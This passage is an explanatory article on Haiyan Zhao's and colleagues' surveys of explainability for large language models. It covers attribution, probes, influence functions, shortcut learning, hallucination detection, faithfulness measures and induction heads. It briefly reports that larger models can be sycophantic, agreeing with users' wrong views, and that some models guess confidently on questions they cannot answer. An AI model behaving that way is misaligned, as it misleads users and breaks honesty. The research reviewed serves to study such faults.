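# Haiyan Zhao on what explainability contributes to trustworthy and aligned language models

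## What Zhao and her coauthors claim for explainability

In machine learning, explainability is the ability to present a model's behaviour in terms that people understand. This is hard to do for large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. What an LLM learns is stored in billions of numbers called parameters, and an engineer can read all of them and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers therefore develop separate methods for explaining models, a field called explainable AI (XAI).

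Zhao studied automation and control engineering in Wuhan before starting a doctorate under Mengnan Du at the New Jersey Institute of Technology in 2023. She lists her research interests on her own page as explainable AI and LLM alignment, the effort to make models act according to human values.

Zhao's view of what explanations are good for comes from three joint papers, all mainly reviews of other people's work. The broadest, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, classifies the available techniques and the ways of checking them. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, reviews what researchers have learned from these techniques about where a model keeps its knowledge and how it comes to generalise during training. *Usable XAI* (2024, revised May 2025), by Wu, Zhao and colleagues, reviews how people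 can use explanations and adds some small experiments of the group's own. Zhao is one of its four equal first authors.

### From trust and debugging to alignment

Zhao and colleagues open the survey with two reasons for wanting explanations. The first is that an understandable account of how a model reached a prediction should give users "appropriate trust" in it "without requiring technical expertise". Users who learn where a model is weak ought to trust it less there, so an explanation that only ever raised their confidence would not produce appropriate trust. The second reason is that explanations help researchers and developers debug models, find unintended biases and risks, compare models, and follow how a model's capabilities change over time.

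A developer will put up with a page of numbers if they are accurate, but a user needs something short and readable, and usually can't check it.

Zhao and colleagues make a stronger claim in the survey's short section on safety and ethics, where they call explainability techniques "vital to audit these powerful models and ensure alignment with human values". Without these techniques, they argue, people will struggle to analyse or limit harms such as misinformation, bias and social manipulation. Ensuring alignment is a much higher standard than debugging, where a method can miss half the bugs and still be useful. The survey supports the debugging claim with experiments, but supports the alignment claim mostly with argument. A year later, in *Towards Uncovering*, Zhao and colleagues describe the progress so far in editing, pruning and aligning models as "relatively modest".

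*Usable XAI* shifts the focus from producing explanations to using them. Wu and colleagues complain that their field often stops after producing and visualizing an explanation, perhaps with some remarks on the model's strengths and weaknesses. Quantifying a model's fairness or security, or repairing the model, remains difficult. They call this neglected step "the last mile".

Zhao and her coauthors see two obstacles. First, someone has to decide what the model should be doing or check the explanations for faults, which takes the human labour that automation was supposed to save. Second, the methods are statistical and mathematical tools, and practitioners in other fields often expect something else from an explanation. In response, the paper offers ten strategies, seven of which use explanations to improve AI systems and three of which use LLMs to improve explanations. By this standard, an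 explanation is valuable for what it lets someone diagnose or fix, which is demanding because a perfectly correct explanation can suggest no repair.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as why a model labelled a film review negative, while a global explanation accounts for what the model, or one of its parts, has learned. The survey treats "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. Other writers use the two terms for nearly the same distinction as that between local and global explanations. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses "interpretability" for how models operate in general and "explainability" for why they produce a specific output.

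**Attribution** is the most common local method. It gives each input word a score for how much the word contributed to the output. The simplest version hides one word and measures the damage. Write $p(\hat{y}\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives its output $\hat{y}$ on the input $x$, and $\tilde{x}_n$ for the same input with the $n$-th word hidden. The score of that word is then

$$a_n = p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid \tilde{x}_n),$$

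so a large drop in probability means that the word mattered. Wu and colleagues use a related method on a question about who was president of France in 1250. The model answered, correctly, that there was no such president. "Who" and "president" contributed most to the opening words "There was no", "France" and "1250" to the phrase "president in France", and "1250" again to the date at the end. A person would probably have guessed the same. That is encouraging, though it is one example, and agreement with human expectations does not prove the scores right.

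**Probes** are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text, to test whether they carry some piece of information. To test whether a certain layer encodes parts of speech, for example, a researcher runs sentences with known grammatical labels through the model, records the layer's activations, and trains the probe to predict the labels while the model stays frozen. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the layer probably carries the information. Zhao and colleagues report that studies of this kind found that lower layers predict word-level grammar better and higher layers capture more of the meaning. But the probe may have learned the task by itself. A partial remedy is to train the same probe on an unrelated control task and see whether it does just as well.

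**Analysis of internal components** directly examines single neurons, attention heads (units that carry information from one word to another), and circuits (groups of connected parts that perform an operation together). In one project the survey describes, OpenAI had GPT-4 explain neurons in a much smaller model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 summarised what the passages that strongly activated a neuron had in common, then used its summary to predict the neuron's activity on new text. A summary scored higher when the prediction matched the real activity more closely. The survey illustrates this with a neuron that responds to citations. Many neurons are hard to label this way because they respond to several unrelated things. Wu and colleagues cite work on the larger key-value units inside a network's layers, which found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per unit.

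**Tracing to training data** looks for the documents behind an output. The usual measure is the influence function, which estimates how the model's error on an example $z$ would change if a training document $z_i$ had been absent, without training the model again. Up to its sign and a constant factor, the estimate is

$$g(z)^{\top} H^{-1} g(z_i).$$

Here $g(z)$ and $g(z_i)$ are the gradients of the error on the example and on the document. They describe how each would change the trained parameters, and $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, corrects for the curvature of the error. $H$ has one entry for every pair of parameters, or about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with seven billion parameters, so in practice everyone approximates it. Another approach, which takes less computation, looks for training texts whose internal representation resembles that of the output, but Wu and colleagues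 use a toy example to show how it can fail. A model may be able to work out 100+100 because it learned from "1+1=2" and "2+2=4", and a search for similar texts may miss both.

**A model's own explanation of its answer** is the most readable kind. The reasoning steps a model writes before it answers are called its chain of thought. For example, if a user asks for the capital of the country where Plainfield Town Hall stands, the model may first write that the hall is in the United States, whose capital is Washington, D.C. The model can also justify an answer afterwards.

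Whether any such account deserves belief depends on a distinction that both the survey and *Usable XAI* draw between faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what actually produced the output, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. In the survey's example, a model must fill in the missing name in a sentence about a country established on July 4, 1776, and a human annotator marks the date as the reason for answering "the United States". An explanation that points to the date is therefore plausible. But it would be unfaithful if the model would have written "the United States" whatever the date, merely because the name is so common in its training text, and no reader could tell by looking at the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore mostly measure plausibility. Zhao and colleagues want automatic tests for faithfulness, which change the input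 and check how the output changes.

### Why older methods fit large models badly

The survey divides language models into fine-tuned and prompted models, based on how people use them. Developers train a fine-tuned model first on unlabelled text, then on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. Fine-tuned models like Google's BERT typically have up to a billion parameters. Users give a prompted model its task in words, perhaps with a few examples, and it needs no further training for that task. Prompted models are usually much larger. They include base models, which have had only the first round of training, and assistant models such as GPT-4 and Claude, which developers train further on instructions and human preferences.

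Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why the older methods transfer poorly to prompted models. These models rely on reasoning, which makes explanations of individual examples less meaningful. The simple stand-in models that some methods fit to a network's behaviour cannot capture such intricate reasoning. The older methods also require an impractical amount of computation.

Wu and colleagues point out another difficulty, which arises with free text. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a drop in the probability of "positive" means the model is less confident in that label. An LLM can express the same verdict as "it is a positive review" or "the audience thinks the movie is great". Hiding a word may make one phrasing less likely and the other more likely without changing the verdict, so the attribution score reflects the word's effect on phrasing rather than on meaning.

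They also set out how much computation each attribution method needs. In the table below, the prompt has $N$ words and the answer has $M$ words. A forward run passes the text through the model once. A backward pass computes gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each input. The last column shows an example with a 20-word prompt and a 100-word answer, using round numbers of 50 steps and 1,000 samples.

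| Method | Forward runs | Backward passes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one word at a time | about $N$ | none | 20 forward |
| Gradient × input | about 1 | about $M$ | 1 forward, 100 backward |
| Integrated gradients | one per step | steps × $M$ | 50 forward, 5,000 backward |
| LIME | one per altered sample | none | 1,000 forward |
| Exact SHAP | about $2^N$ | none | 1,048,576 forward |

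SHAP takes so much computation because it treats the words as players in a cooperative game and works out what each word adds to every possible combination of the others. Each word is either in or out, so $N$ words give $2^N$ combinations, which is over a million for 20 words and over a billion for 30. Nobody needs to run SHAP exactly, and the survey lists several approximations. The least demanding methods in the table take little computation, so computation alone does not rule attribution out.

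The methods that need less compute sacrifice some faithfulness. Masking one word at a time assumes that words act independently. In a review that calls a film "terrible, awful", either word may be enough for the model to classify the review as negative, so hiding one changes little and both can score near zero. A plain gradient describes only tiny changes around the actual input. Integrated gradients addresses this by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral starting point to the real input, but each step requires another run of the model.

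### The objection from human-centred research

Even if word scores were faithful and took less computing to produce, most users still could not do much with them. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, challenge the assumption that explaining AI means opening the black box. They argue that LLMs have made the box harder to open, especially for people who are not AI experts, and that researchers should look for explanations outside the box and around its edges. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) recommends starting from why people seek explanations. It draws on Miller's review of social science, and a list of word scores does little of what Miller found people do when they explain, which is to contrast (why this and not that), pick out the few causes that matter, go back and forth with the listener, and adapt to whoever is asking.

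The objection also applies to developers. According to *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026), explanations often fail people when they need to step in and repair something, and many methods reveal defects without guaranteeing that none remain. The missing guarantee is tolerable in a debugging aid but is a serious gap in an audit.

Wu and colleagues concede much of this. They agree that an explanation can satisfy a technical audience and be of little value to anyone else. They also think complete transparency looks "increasingly unfeasible" for models of this size, so researchers should choose what to explain for each task. They propose using LLMs to translate explanations for non-technical users. An LLM can describe a neuron's activity in a phrase, as in the OpenAI project. It can also explain a smaller text classifier by finding the words that decided a label and replacing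 them until the label changes, which gives users a simple rule about which word substitutions change the label. Finally, an LLM can explain its own answers.

Translation of this kind addresses half of the complaint by making explanations readable, but it does less for users whose questions aren't about the inside of the model. It also brings back the problem of faithfulness, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that explanations obtained by prompting are less reliable than numerical methods with good theoretical foundations. How much this matters depends on whether someone can check the translation. They can test a neuron's description by seeing whether it predicts the neuron's real activity, and confirm a claim about a flipped label by running the classifier once more. There is no such simple check for a model's explanation of its own answer, which is the kind ordinary users are most likely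 to read. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) starts from the same difficulty and proposes a smaller role for self-explanations, using them to communicate with people who lack technical expertise and to support their decisions and deliberation.

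## Finding shortcuts and hallucinations

A developer who suspects that a model has a particular fault can look for it in attribution scores, which measure how much each word of the prompt contributed to each word of the answer. Reading the scores one answer at a time is slow, so Wu and colleagues propose a way to automate it. The developer condenses each answer's scores into a few features suited to the fault, such as the average score of the nouns in the prompt, and then trains a small classifier on answers that people have already marked as good or bad. The classifier learns to predict from these features whether the model behaved properly.

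People still have to decide what counts as a good answer, but only for the training examples. The classifier's accuracy on new answers shows how useful the explanation is, so nobody has to find it convincing.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a surface cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Ordinary test scores rarely expose shortcuts, because test data usually comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same cues. Zhao and colleagues' main example of debugging with explanations is *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021), by Du, Manjunatha and colleagues. Du later became Zhao's doctoral supervisor.

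The study fine-tuned BERT and a smaller related model on two tasks. In MNLI, the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In FEVER, it predicts whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to do either.

To see which words the models relied on, Du and colleagues used Integrated Gradients. A plain gradient captures only tiny changes in the input, and a model that is already certain barely responds to them. Suppose a model's output is $f(x)=\min(2x,1)$, where $x$ is the strength of one word, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). At $x=1$ the gradient is zero, although the word is responsible for the entire output. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over $m$ steps between a neutral baseline $x_0$ and the real input $x$, then multiplying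 by the distance between them:

$$g(x) = (x - x_0)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f_y\!\left(x_0+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x_0)\right)}{\partial x}.$$

Here $f_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label $y$. In the toy example, the gradient is 2 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is 1 and the word gets credit for the full output. Du and colleagues took 50 steps from a baseline of zeros. Since a model represents each word as a long list of numbers, they condensed each word's gradients into a single score.

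They then compared these scores with the statistics of the training data. For each word $w$ and label $y$ they computed the local mutual information,

$$p(w,y)\cdot\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)},$$

which is large when a word is common and also leans strongly towards one label. The words at the top of this ranking were mostly function words, negations, punctuation and numbers. Many of them are there because of how people wrote the datasets: asked for a contradiction, a paid annotator often just adds "not" or "never". On MNLI, the word with the highest attribution belonged to the top 5% of the ranking in 25.3% of training examples, and at least one of the three highest did in 66.0%. On FEVER the figures were 10.8% and 31.4%.

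These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a randomly chosen word would fall in the top 5%. That could happen quite often, because function words and punctuation make up much of ordinary English.

Du and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring word was usually in the same text of each pair. On MNLI it was in the hypothesis in 76% to 96% of examples, depending on the label, and on FEVER it was in the claim in 84% to almost 100%. A model that uses only the hypothesis can't determine whether it follows from the premise. But the researchers computed attributions only through the last part of the network, after BERT had already mixed information from both texts, so a high score on a word in the hypothesis may partly reflect the premise.

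Their best evidence of a shortcut comes from an experiment that altered the data, not from attribution. They added an unusual quotation mark to 10% of the training examples in which the hypothesis followed from the premise, then put the same mark on every test example. The model then answered "follows" for every test example.

Du and colleagues also studied when in training models learn shortcuts. They split the MNLI training data into a half rich in shortcuts and a harder half, and trained on the shortcut half first. Accuracy on held-out examples rose quickly during that half, then fell during the harder one. They conclude that in normal training, where the examples are mixed, models pick up the shortcuts first.

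Du and colleagues also used the attribution scores to reduce reliance on shortcuts. They rated each training example by how strongly it encouraged a shortcut, based on the scores and how little they changed between early and late training. They then trained a second model with softer targets for the highly rated examples, to make it less confident about them. Accuracy on HANS, a set of artificial sentence pairs designed so that such shortcuts fail, rose from 52.2% to 58.0%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 84%.

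As a control, Du and colleagues shuffled the ratings randomly among the examples. HANS accuracy still rose to 55.3%, so about half of the gain came from softening targets in general. On a second difficult test set, the real ratings raised accuracy from 75.4% to 77.1%, while the shuffled ones lowered it to 73.7%. Knowing which examples contained shortcuts therefore helped, but it didn't account for the full gain on HANS.

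Zhao, with He, Deng and colleagues (2023), proposed a simpler repair in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*. They first train a teacher model normally. If the teacher is more than 90% confident about a training example, they treat the example as a likely shortcut and compute a shortcut degree $s$ from the confidence. They then add a dummy label and move part of the correct answer's weight to it, so that the target $[0,1,0]$ becomes $[0,1-s,0,s]$. They train a student model on the original targets for two rounds and on the softened ones after that. The dummy label is not needed after training.

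The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent. HANS tests for shortcuts learned from MNLI. The two symmetric sets test for shortcuts learned from FEVER by using the same cue words with both "supports" and "refutes". Regularised confidence is an earlier method that also discourages overconfident predictions.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric 1 | Symmetric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
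| Ordinary | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 62.2 |
| Soft label encoding | 81.2 | 68.1 | 87.5 | 60.3 | 66.9 |
| Regularised confidence | 84.3 | 69.1 | 86.4 | 60.5 | 66.2 |

Soft label encoding improved all three FEVER scores. It lowered ordinary accuracy on MNLI by 3.3 points, and the earlier method did better on both MNLI and HANS.

The study is weaker evidence for explainability than it first appears, because soft label encoding uses no explanations. The method relies on the teacher's confidence, which was above the threshold more often on ordinary test data than on the sets built to defeat shortcuts. But a model can also be confident because an example is easy, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one way of measuring shortcuts. Attribution had helped to show that the problem existed, but the teacher's confidence, which takes much less computation, was enough to reduce it.

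Both repairs require retraining the model, a serious limitation for the largest ones. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in prompted models, reports that researchers rarely fine-tune large models to remove shortcuts. They mostly intervene while the model is running, for example by correcting its output probabilities. Prompted models also have shortcuts of their own. For example, Zhao and colleagues count it as a shortcut when a model uses information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle.

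### Predicting whether an answer is right

Wu and colleagues tested their procedure on Vicuna-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They used 950 questions from MultiRC, a reading test in which each answer depends on several sentences of a paragraph. People had marked the relevant sentences for each question. Vicuna should be more likely to answer correctly if it draws on those sentences.

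Wu and colleagues multiplied the gradient for each input word by the word's representation to get a score for each pair of input and output words. They rescaled the scores to a maximum of 10 and set scores of 2 or less to zero. An input word's overall importance then depended on how widely its influence was spread. A word that affects a single output word gets 1, and a word that affects four equally gets about 3. They averaged the importance of the words in each sentence to find which sentences mattered most.

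A small language model, DistilBERT, then took those sentences and Vicuna's answer as input and predicted whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the researchers also trained one version of the classifier with the whole paragraph and another with the sentences people had marked. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are relevant with the share of relevant items that are flagged. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Both are given in percent.

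| Text given to the classifier | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paragraph | 56.9 | 63.4 |
| Sentences chosen by attribution | 64.1 | 71.5 |
| Sentences chosen by people | 67.6 | 73.1 |

Attribution closed about two thirds of the F1 gap between the whole paragraph and the human selection, without anyone marking sentences. This is the most encouraging result among the group's own case studies. Some of the gain may come from giving a small classifier less text. A comparison with sentences that merely share words with the question would help settle this, but Wu and colleagues do not report one. An AUC of 71.5 also leaves too many errors for medical question answering, which they mention as an application.

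### Hallucinations

A hallucination is output that conflicts with known facts or cannot be checked against them. Zhao and colleagues trace hallucinations partly to the training data. Some facts appear too rarely for a model to learn them, and repeated text makes it waste capacity on memorisation. In one experiment they cite, repeating 10% of the training data made a model with 800 million parameters perform only as well as one half its size.

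Hallucinations also arise from how models use what they have learned. Models often rely on memorised sentences and statistical patterns when a question calls for reasoning. They may also choose a word that often appears with the subject over the correct answer, which is another kind of shortcut. They also tend to be overconfident and to misjudge the limits of their knowledge. A researcher might have to trace a particular false answer to training documents to confirm its cause.

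Wu and colleagues built their hallucination detector on the narrower idea that the balance of attribution between different kinds of words in a prompt should reveal hallucinations. For example, someone asks for a story about "King Renoit", who does not exist, and the model tells one about the Three Musketeers. The command ("tell me a story") has shaped the answer much more than the subject has. The detector relies on this imbalance being typical of hallucinations.

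They tested the idea on 632 ChatGPT answers whose individual facts people had checked, keeping only answers that were almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. ChatGPT's gradients are not public, so they computed attributions by running the prompts and answers through Vicuna. They averaged the scores for each part of speech, which gave 82 numbers per answer, and trained a simple classifier on 80% of the answers. The scores describe how Vicuna processes ChatGPT's text, so they don't explain what ChatGPT did, but they could still help detect its errors.

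In the May 2025 revision of the paper, the detector has an F1 of 81.4 and an accuracy of 70.2%. Wu and colleagues call this competitive with FacTool, a fact-checking system that used GPT-4 and had an F1 of 82.6 and an accuracy of 73.0%. They present the result as a sign that small models can diagnose large ones.

The figures for random guessing undermine this. Random guessing had a precision of 88.4%, meaning that 88.4% of the answers it flagged really were hallucinations. A detector that flags answers at random finds hallucinations at the rate they occur in the test set, so about 88% of the test answers were hallucinations. A detector that flagged every answer would have about 88% accuracy and an F1 of 94, better than any system in the comparison.

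The published figures also show how often the detector raises false alarms. Out of 1,000 such answers, 884 would be hallucinations and 116 would be sound. The detector finds 74.2% of the hallucinations, or 656. Since its precision is 90.2%, it must flag about 728 answers in all, including 72 of the 116 sound ones, or 62%. The same calculation for the other systems gives the third column of the table.

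| Detector | Hallucinations flagged | Sound answers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50.6% |
| Vectara (small fine-tuned model) | 61% | 50% | 59.5% |
| FacTool with GPT-4 | 73% | 27% | 73.0% |
| Attribution through Vicuna | 74% | 62% | 70.2% |
| Attribution through Mistral-7B | 75% | 73% | 69.6% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 88.4% |

A useful detector flags hallucinations much more often than sound answers. FacTool does, but the Mistral version of the attribution detector flags both at nearly the same rate. The Vicuna version looks slightly better, but the test set had only about 126 answers. About 15 of them were sound, and the detector flagged roughly 9 of those. At the rate it flagged hallucinations, it would have flagged 11, and a difference of two answers could easily be chance. The experiment gives little reason to believe that attribution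 detects hallucinations.

Other signals address overconfidence more directly. A developer can ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, or look at the probability the model assigned to each word in its answer. Wu and colleagues also mention probes that test whether a model contains the information needed to answer a question. Unlike the attributions from Vicuna, a probe examines the model that produces the answer. It needs access to that model's activations, so outside users of a closed system like ChatGPT can't use one.

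To reduce hallucinations, Zhao and colleagues recommend larger models, better fine-tuning data and changes to how models train. They discuss size first, writing that "scaling is always a good step to take". They cite PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that memorised rare facts better than smaller models did. But they also report that larger models can be more sycophantic, meaning that they agree with the user's view even when it is wrong.

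Recent models show that hallucination can change independently of general ability. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 61 on a general index, the same as its predecessor, while *GPT-6 Astra* (LeMagIT, 2026) reports a significant fall in hallucinations. According to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the later GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on a test of factual knowledge but guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis had measured this rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

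These comparisons use models from different companies, so they don't isolate the effect of size. They do show that a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess when it should decline to answer. Scaling may reduce the number of questions a model can't answer correctly without changing how it responds to those that remain.

### Testing the explanations themselves

When a diagnosis fails, the fault may lie in the idea behind it or in the attribution scores. To tell which, a researcher needs to measure the faithfulness of the scores. Two common measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted label $j$ on the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation picks out. Then

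$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j,$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text without those words. Comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting the words that mattered ought to hurt the prediction. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because those words alone ought to produce nearly the same prediction.

Suppose a model is 95% sure that a film review is negative, and an explanation picks out "terrible" and "awful". Without those two words the probability drops to 30%, and with only those words it is 90%. Comprehensiveness is 0.65 and sufficiency is 0.05, both good. Now suppose the explanation picks out only "terrible". Deleting it lowers the probability only to 92%, because "awful" is still there, while "terrible" alone gives 88%. Sufficiency is still good at 0.07, but comprehensiveness has fallen to 0.03.

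Such disagreement also occurs in practice. Zhao and colleagues report that the same explanation method can rank best by the fraction of words one must delete to change the label and worst by sufficiency. Deleting words also creates unnatural text, so a drop in probability may mean that the deleted words mattered or just that the remaining text is strange. Some models stay confident even when the remaining text is nonsense.

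The measures can still expose an explanation that only looks good. On MultiRC, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, which show how strongly a model links words, with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered inputs. Attention matched the evidence people had marked slightly better than LIME did, scoring 0.244 against 0.208 on a scale up to 1. But its comprehensiveness was only 0.036, close to the 0.029 for randomly chosen words and well below LIME's 0.213.

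A more direct test is to plant a shortcut and see whether the explanation reveals it. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added 20% more examples to three text-classification datasets, and each new example contained invented words that determined its label. In the simplest version, the label depended on a single word. In the others, it depended on whether two words appeared together, or on their order. Models trained on the altered data were almost 100% accurate on new texts with planted words, while models trained on the original data were right half the time, no better than chance. The models trained on the altered data must therefore have been using the planted words, so a faithful explanation method should rank those words first.

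For BERT, the best method was one of the simplest, which scores each word by the size of its gradient. At least 99% of its top-ranked words were planted ones in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and the lowest figure was 87%. Integrated Gradients scored only 29% to 59% with a baseline of zeros, and a better baseline raised its scores but still left them below those of the simpler method. The methods ranked differently for LSTMs, an older type of network. Integrated Gradients did fairly well, but ranking words by gradient size found only about half of the planted words when the shortcut involved two words.

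The studies above use some of the methods that Bastings and colleagues tested. Du and colleagues used Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zeros, although they applied it to an LSTM placed on top of BERT, which Bastings and colleagues did not test. Both case studies by Wu and colleagues start from the gradient multiplied by the input, which also found just 29% to 59% of the planted words in BERT. It might work better or worse in Vicuna. Since the ranking of methods changes with the network, a developer would need to test them on a shortcut planted in their own model before trusting any of them.

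Even then, the test covers only the rule the developer planted. Zhao and colleagues point out that the true explanation of an LLM's output is usually unavailable, and that no benchmark exists for explanations of a model's internal components. They suggest human evaluation and synthetic data as partial substitutes, but human judges mostly assess plausibility, and synthetic data covers only faults that someone has thought of. A method that reliably finds an invented word may still miss a rule such as "two sentences that share many words agree", because highlighting individual words would not reveal it.

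## Explaining where abilities come from

Researchers can check an explanation of a planted shortcut because they know what they planted, but nobody plants most of a large model's skills. An emergent ability is a skill that appears as models grow, although developers did not explicitly train for it. One example is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt while its parameters stay the same. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which the examples had flipped labels, such as "negative" for a glowing review. Large models learned to flip their answers to match, but small models could not.

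The survey lists several open questions about such abilities, including which model architectures produce them and how large and complex a model must be to do well across many language tasks. Other questions are about the data, such as which training examples led to a particular output and whether data quality or quantity matters more. Researchers also need to rule out contamination, where the test questions were already in the training data and the apparent ability is partly memory.

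Zhao and colleagues expect that explaining where abilities come from will make models "more controllable and reliable" and give hints about whether new abilities will soon appear. For example, a developer who knew that a skill depends on a certain component could look for that component during training and test for the skill before release. Outsiders can do little of this with ChatGPT or Claude, whose architectures and training data are unpublished.

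Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly, even though the model improves steadily, because of how people score them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and only a fully correct solution counts. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%.

### Induction heads

Zhao and her coauthors' main example of a mechanism behind in-context learning is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text with help from a head in an earlier layer. If the text contains "A B" and later reaches "A" again, the induction head helps the model predict "B" next.

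1. When the model processes B, the head in the earlier layer copies information about the preceding word into B's representation, which now records that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head looks back for a position that records A as the preceding word, and finds B.
3. The induction head copies B forward, which makes B more likely as the next word.

If a letter mentions "Dr Okafor" once, this mechanism makes "Okafor" likely after the next "Dr", even if the name never appeared in the training data. The match can also be approximate. After an example that labels "dreadful film" as negative, a prompt ending in "awful film" can lead the model to the same label. A copying mechanism could therefore produce what looks like learning from examples.

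The mechanism needs two attention layers because the induction head uses information that the earlier head has already written. Zhao and colleagues report in *Towards Uncovering* that a network with no attention layers learns only which word tends to follow which. A network with one layer also learns patterns that skip over words, as when "keep … in" makes "mind" likely, but induction heads appear only when there is a second layer.

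Induction heads and in-context learning emerge in the same phase of training. This is some evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning, though a common cause could also explain the timing. Researchers found better evidence by altering or disabling induction heads, which changed in-context learning.

However, the theory comes from models with at most two layers, built entirely from attention. LLMs have many more layers and also contain feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge. Zhao and colleagues say that researchers need further experiments to confirm the theory. If two layers are enough for an induction head, the existence of induction heads also can't explain why only large models learned to follow flipped labels.

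The evidence from larger models is mixed. The survey describes a study in which the standard tools for tracing circuits still worked on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers had less success explaining its "correct letter heads", which help the model pick the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice question. Another study found that many attention heads and feed-forward components in OPT-66B were redundant for in-context learning. Redundancy makes experiments that disable a head harder to interpret, because the model may do equally well without a head that it normally uses.

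Other work suggests that LLMs do more than copy. Researchers found "function vectors" in attention heads, which are activation patterns that represent a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Inserting one makes a model perform the task even when the prompt contains no examples. The vectors with strong effects came from the middle layers. Function vectors help explain how a model represents a task it has recognised, but they don't answer the survey's question about minimum scale. Zhao and colleagues also note that larger models represent places and dates more precisely, and that the mechanism behind this is unknown.

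### Tracing abilities to training data

Influence functions, which estimate the effect of a single training document on an output, address the survey's question about which examples lie behind it. Because the full calculation is too large for an LLM, Wu and colleagues tested an approximation called EK-FAC, which uses only feed-forward layers and treats each layer as independent of the others:

$$\sum_{l} g_l(z)^{\top}\left(G_l+\lambda_l I\right)^{-1} g_l(z_i).$$

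Here $g_l$ is the gradient for the parameters of layer $l$ only, $G_l$ approximates the curvature of the error for that layer, and the small term $\lambda_l I$ keeps the calculation stable. The work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so with 32 layers of equal size, inverting a small matrix for each takes about a thousandth of the work of inverting one matrix that covers them all.

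For the test, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers. They then gave each model the first three sentences of an abstract and let it continue. That abstract should be the training document with the most influence on the continuation. They did this for 200 abstracts, ranking each against 99 others by estimated influence. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the right abstract ranked near the top.

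| Model | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-1.5B | 63.7 | 73.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.2 | 68.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 78.1 | 89.4 |
| Chance, with 100 candidates | 5 | 10 |

The May 2025 revision of the paper still gives 1% and 2% for random ranking, which would be right for 500 candidates. The method does far better than chance either way, but the paper compares it only with random ranking. Since the prompt consists of three sentences from the abstract, an ordinary text search would probably find the abstract too. The test shows that influence functions can recover a document the model is continuing, but not that they can find the documents from which a model learned a general skill such as arithmetic.

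Scale also remains a problem. Scoring 100 candidates for one output of LLaMA2-7B took 94 seconds on four A100 graphics processors. At that rate, scoring a billion documents would take about 30 years. Researchers can first narrow the candidates by searching for similar texts, but that search may discard documents that matter for a general skill.

Wu and colleagues object that the method scales well only because it makes strong assumptions that may be false, such as the independence of layers. They add that people often can't understand the results. A reader may see no connection between a document and the output, or be unable to tell from a score whether the document made the output more or less likely. The scores also may not measure what they are supposed to, because the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, and developers usually stop before that. As a result,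 the score is only weakly related to what would happen if someone removed the document and retrained the model.

A reliable way to trace outputs to training data could help with contamination. Wu and colleagues suggest that if an output traces back to exact passages, the model may just be memorising, while influential documents with only an abstract connection to the output would suggest generalisation. The survey also cites a model with 65 billion parameters that performed very well after fine-tuning on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. This suggests that quality matters more than quantity in fine-tuning, but most of the model's knowledge came from the much larger first round of training.

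### Studying models during training

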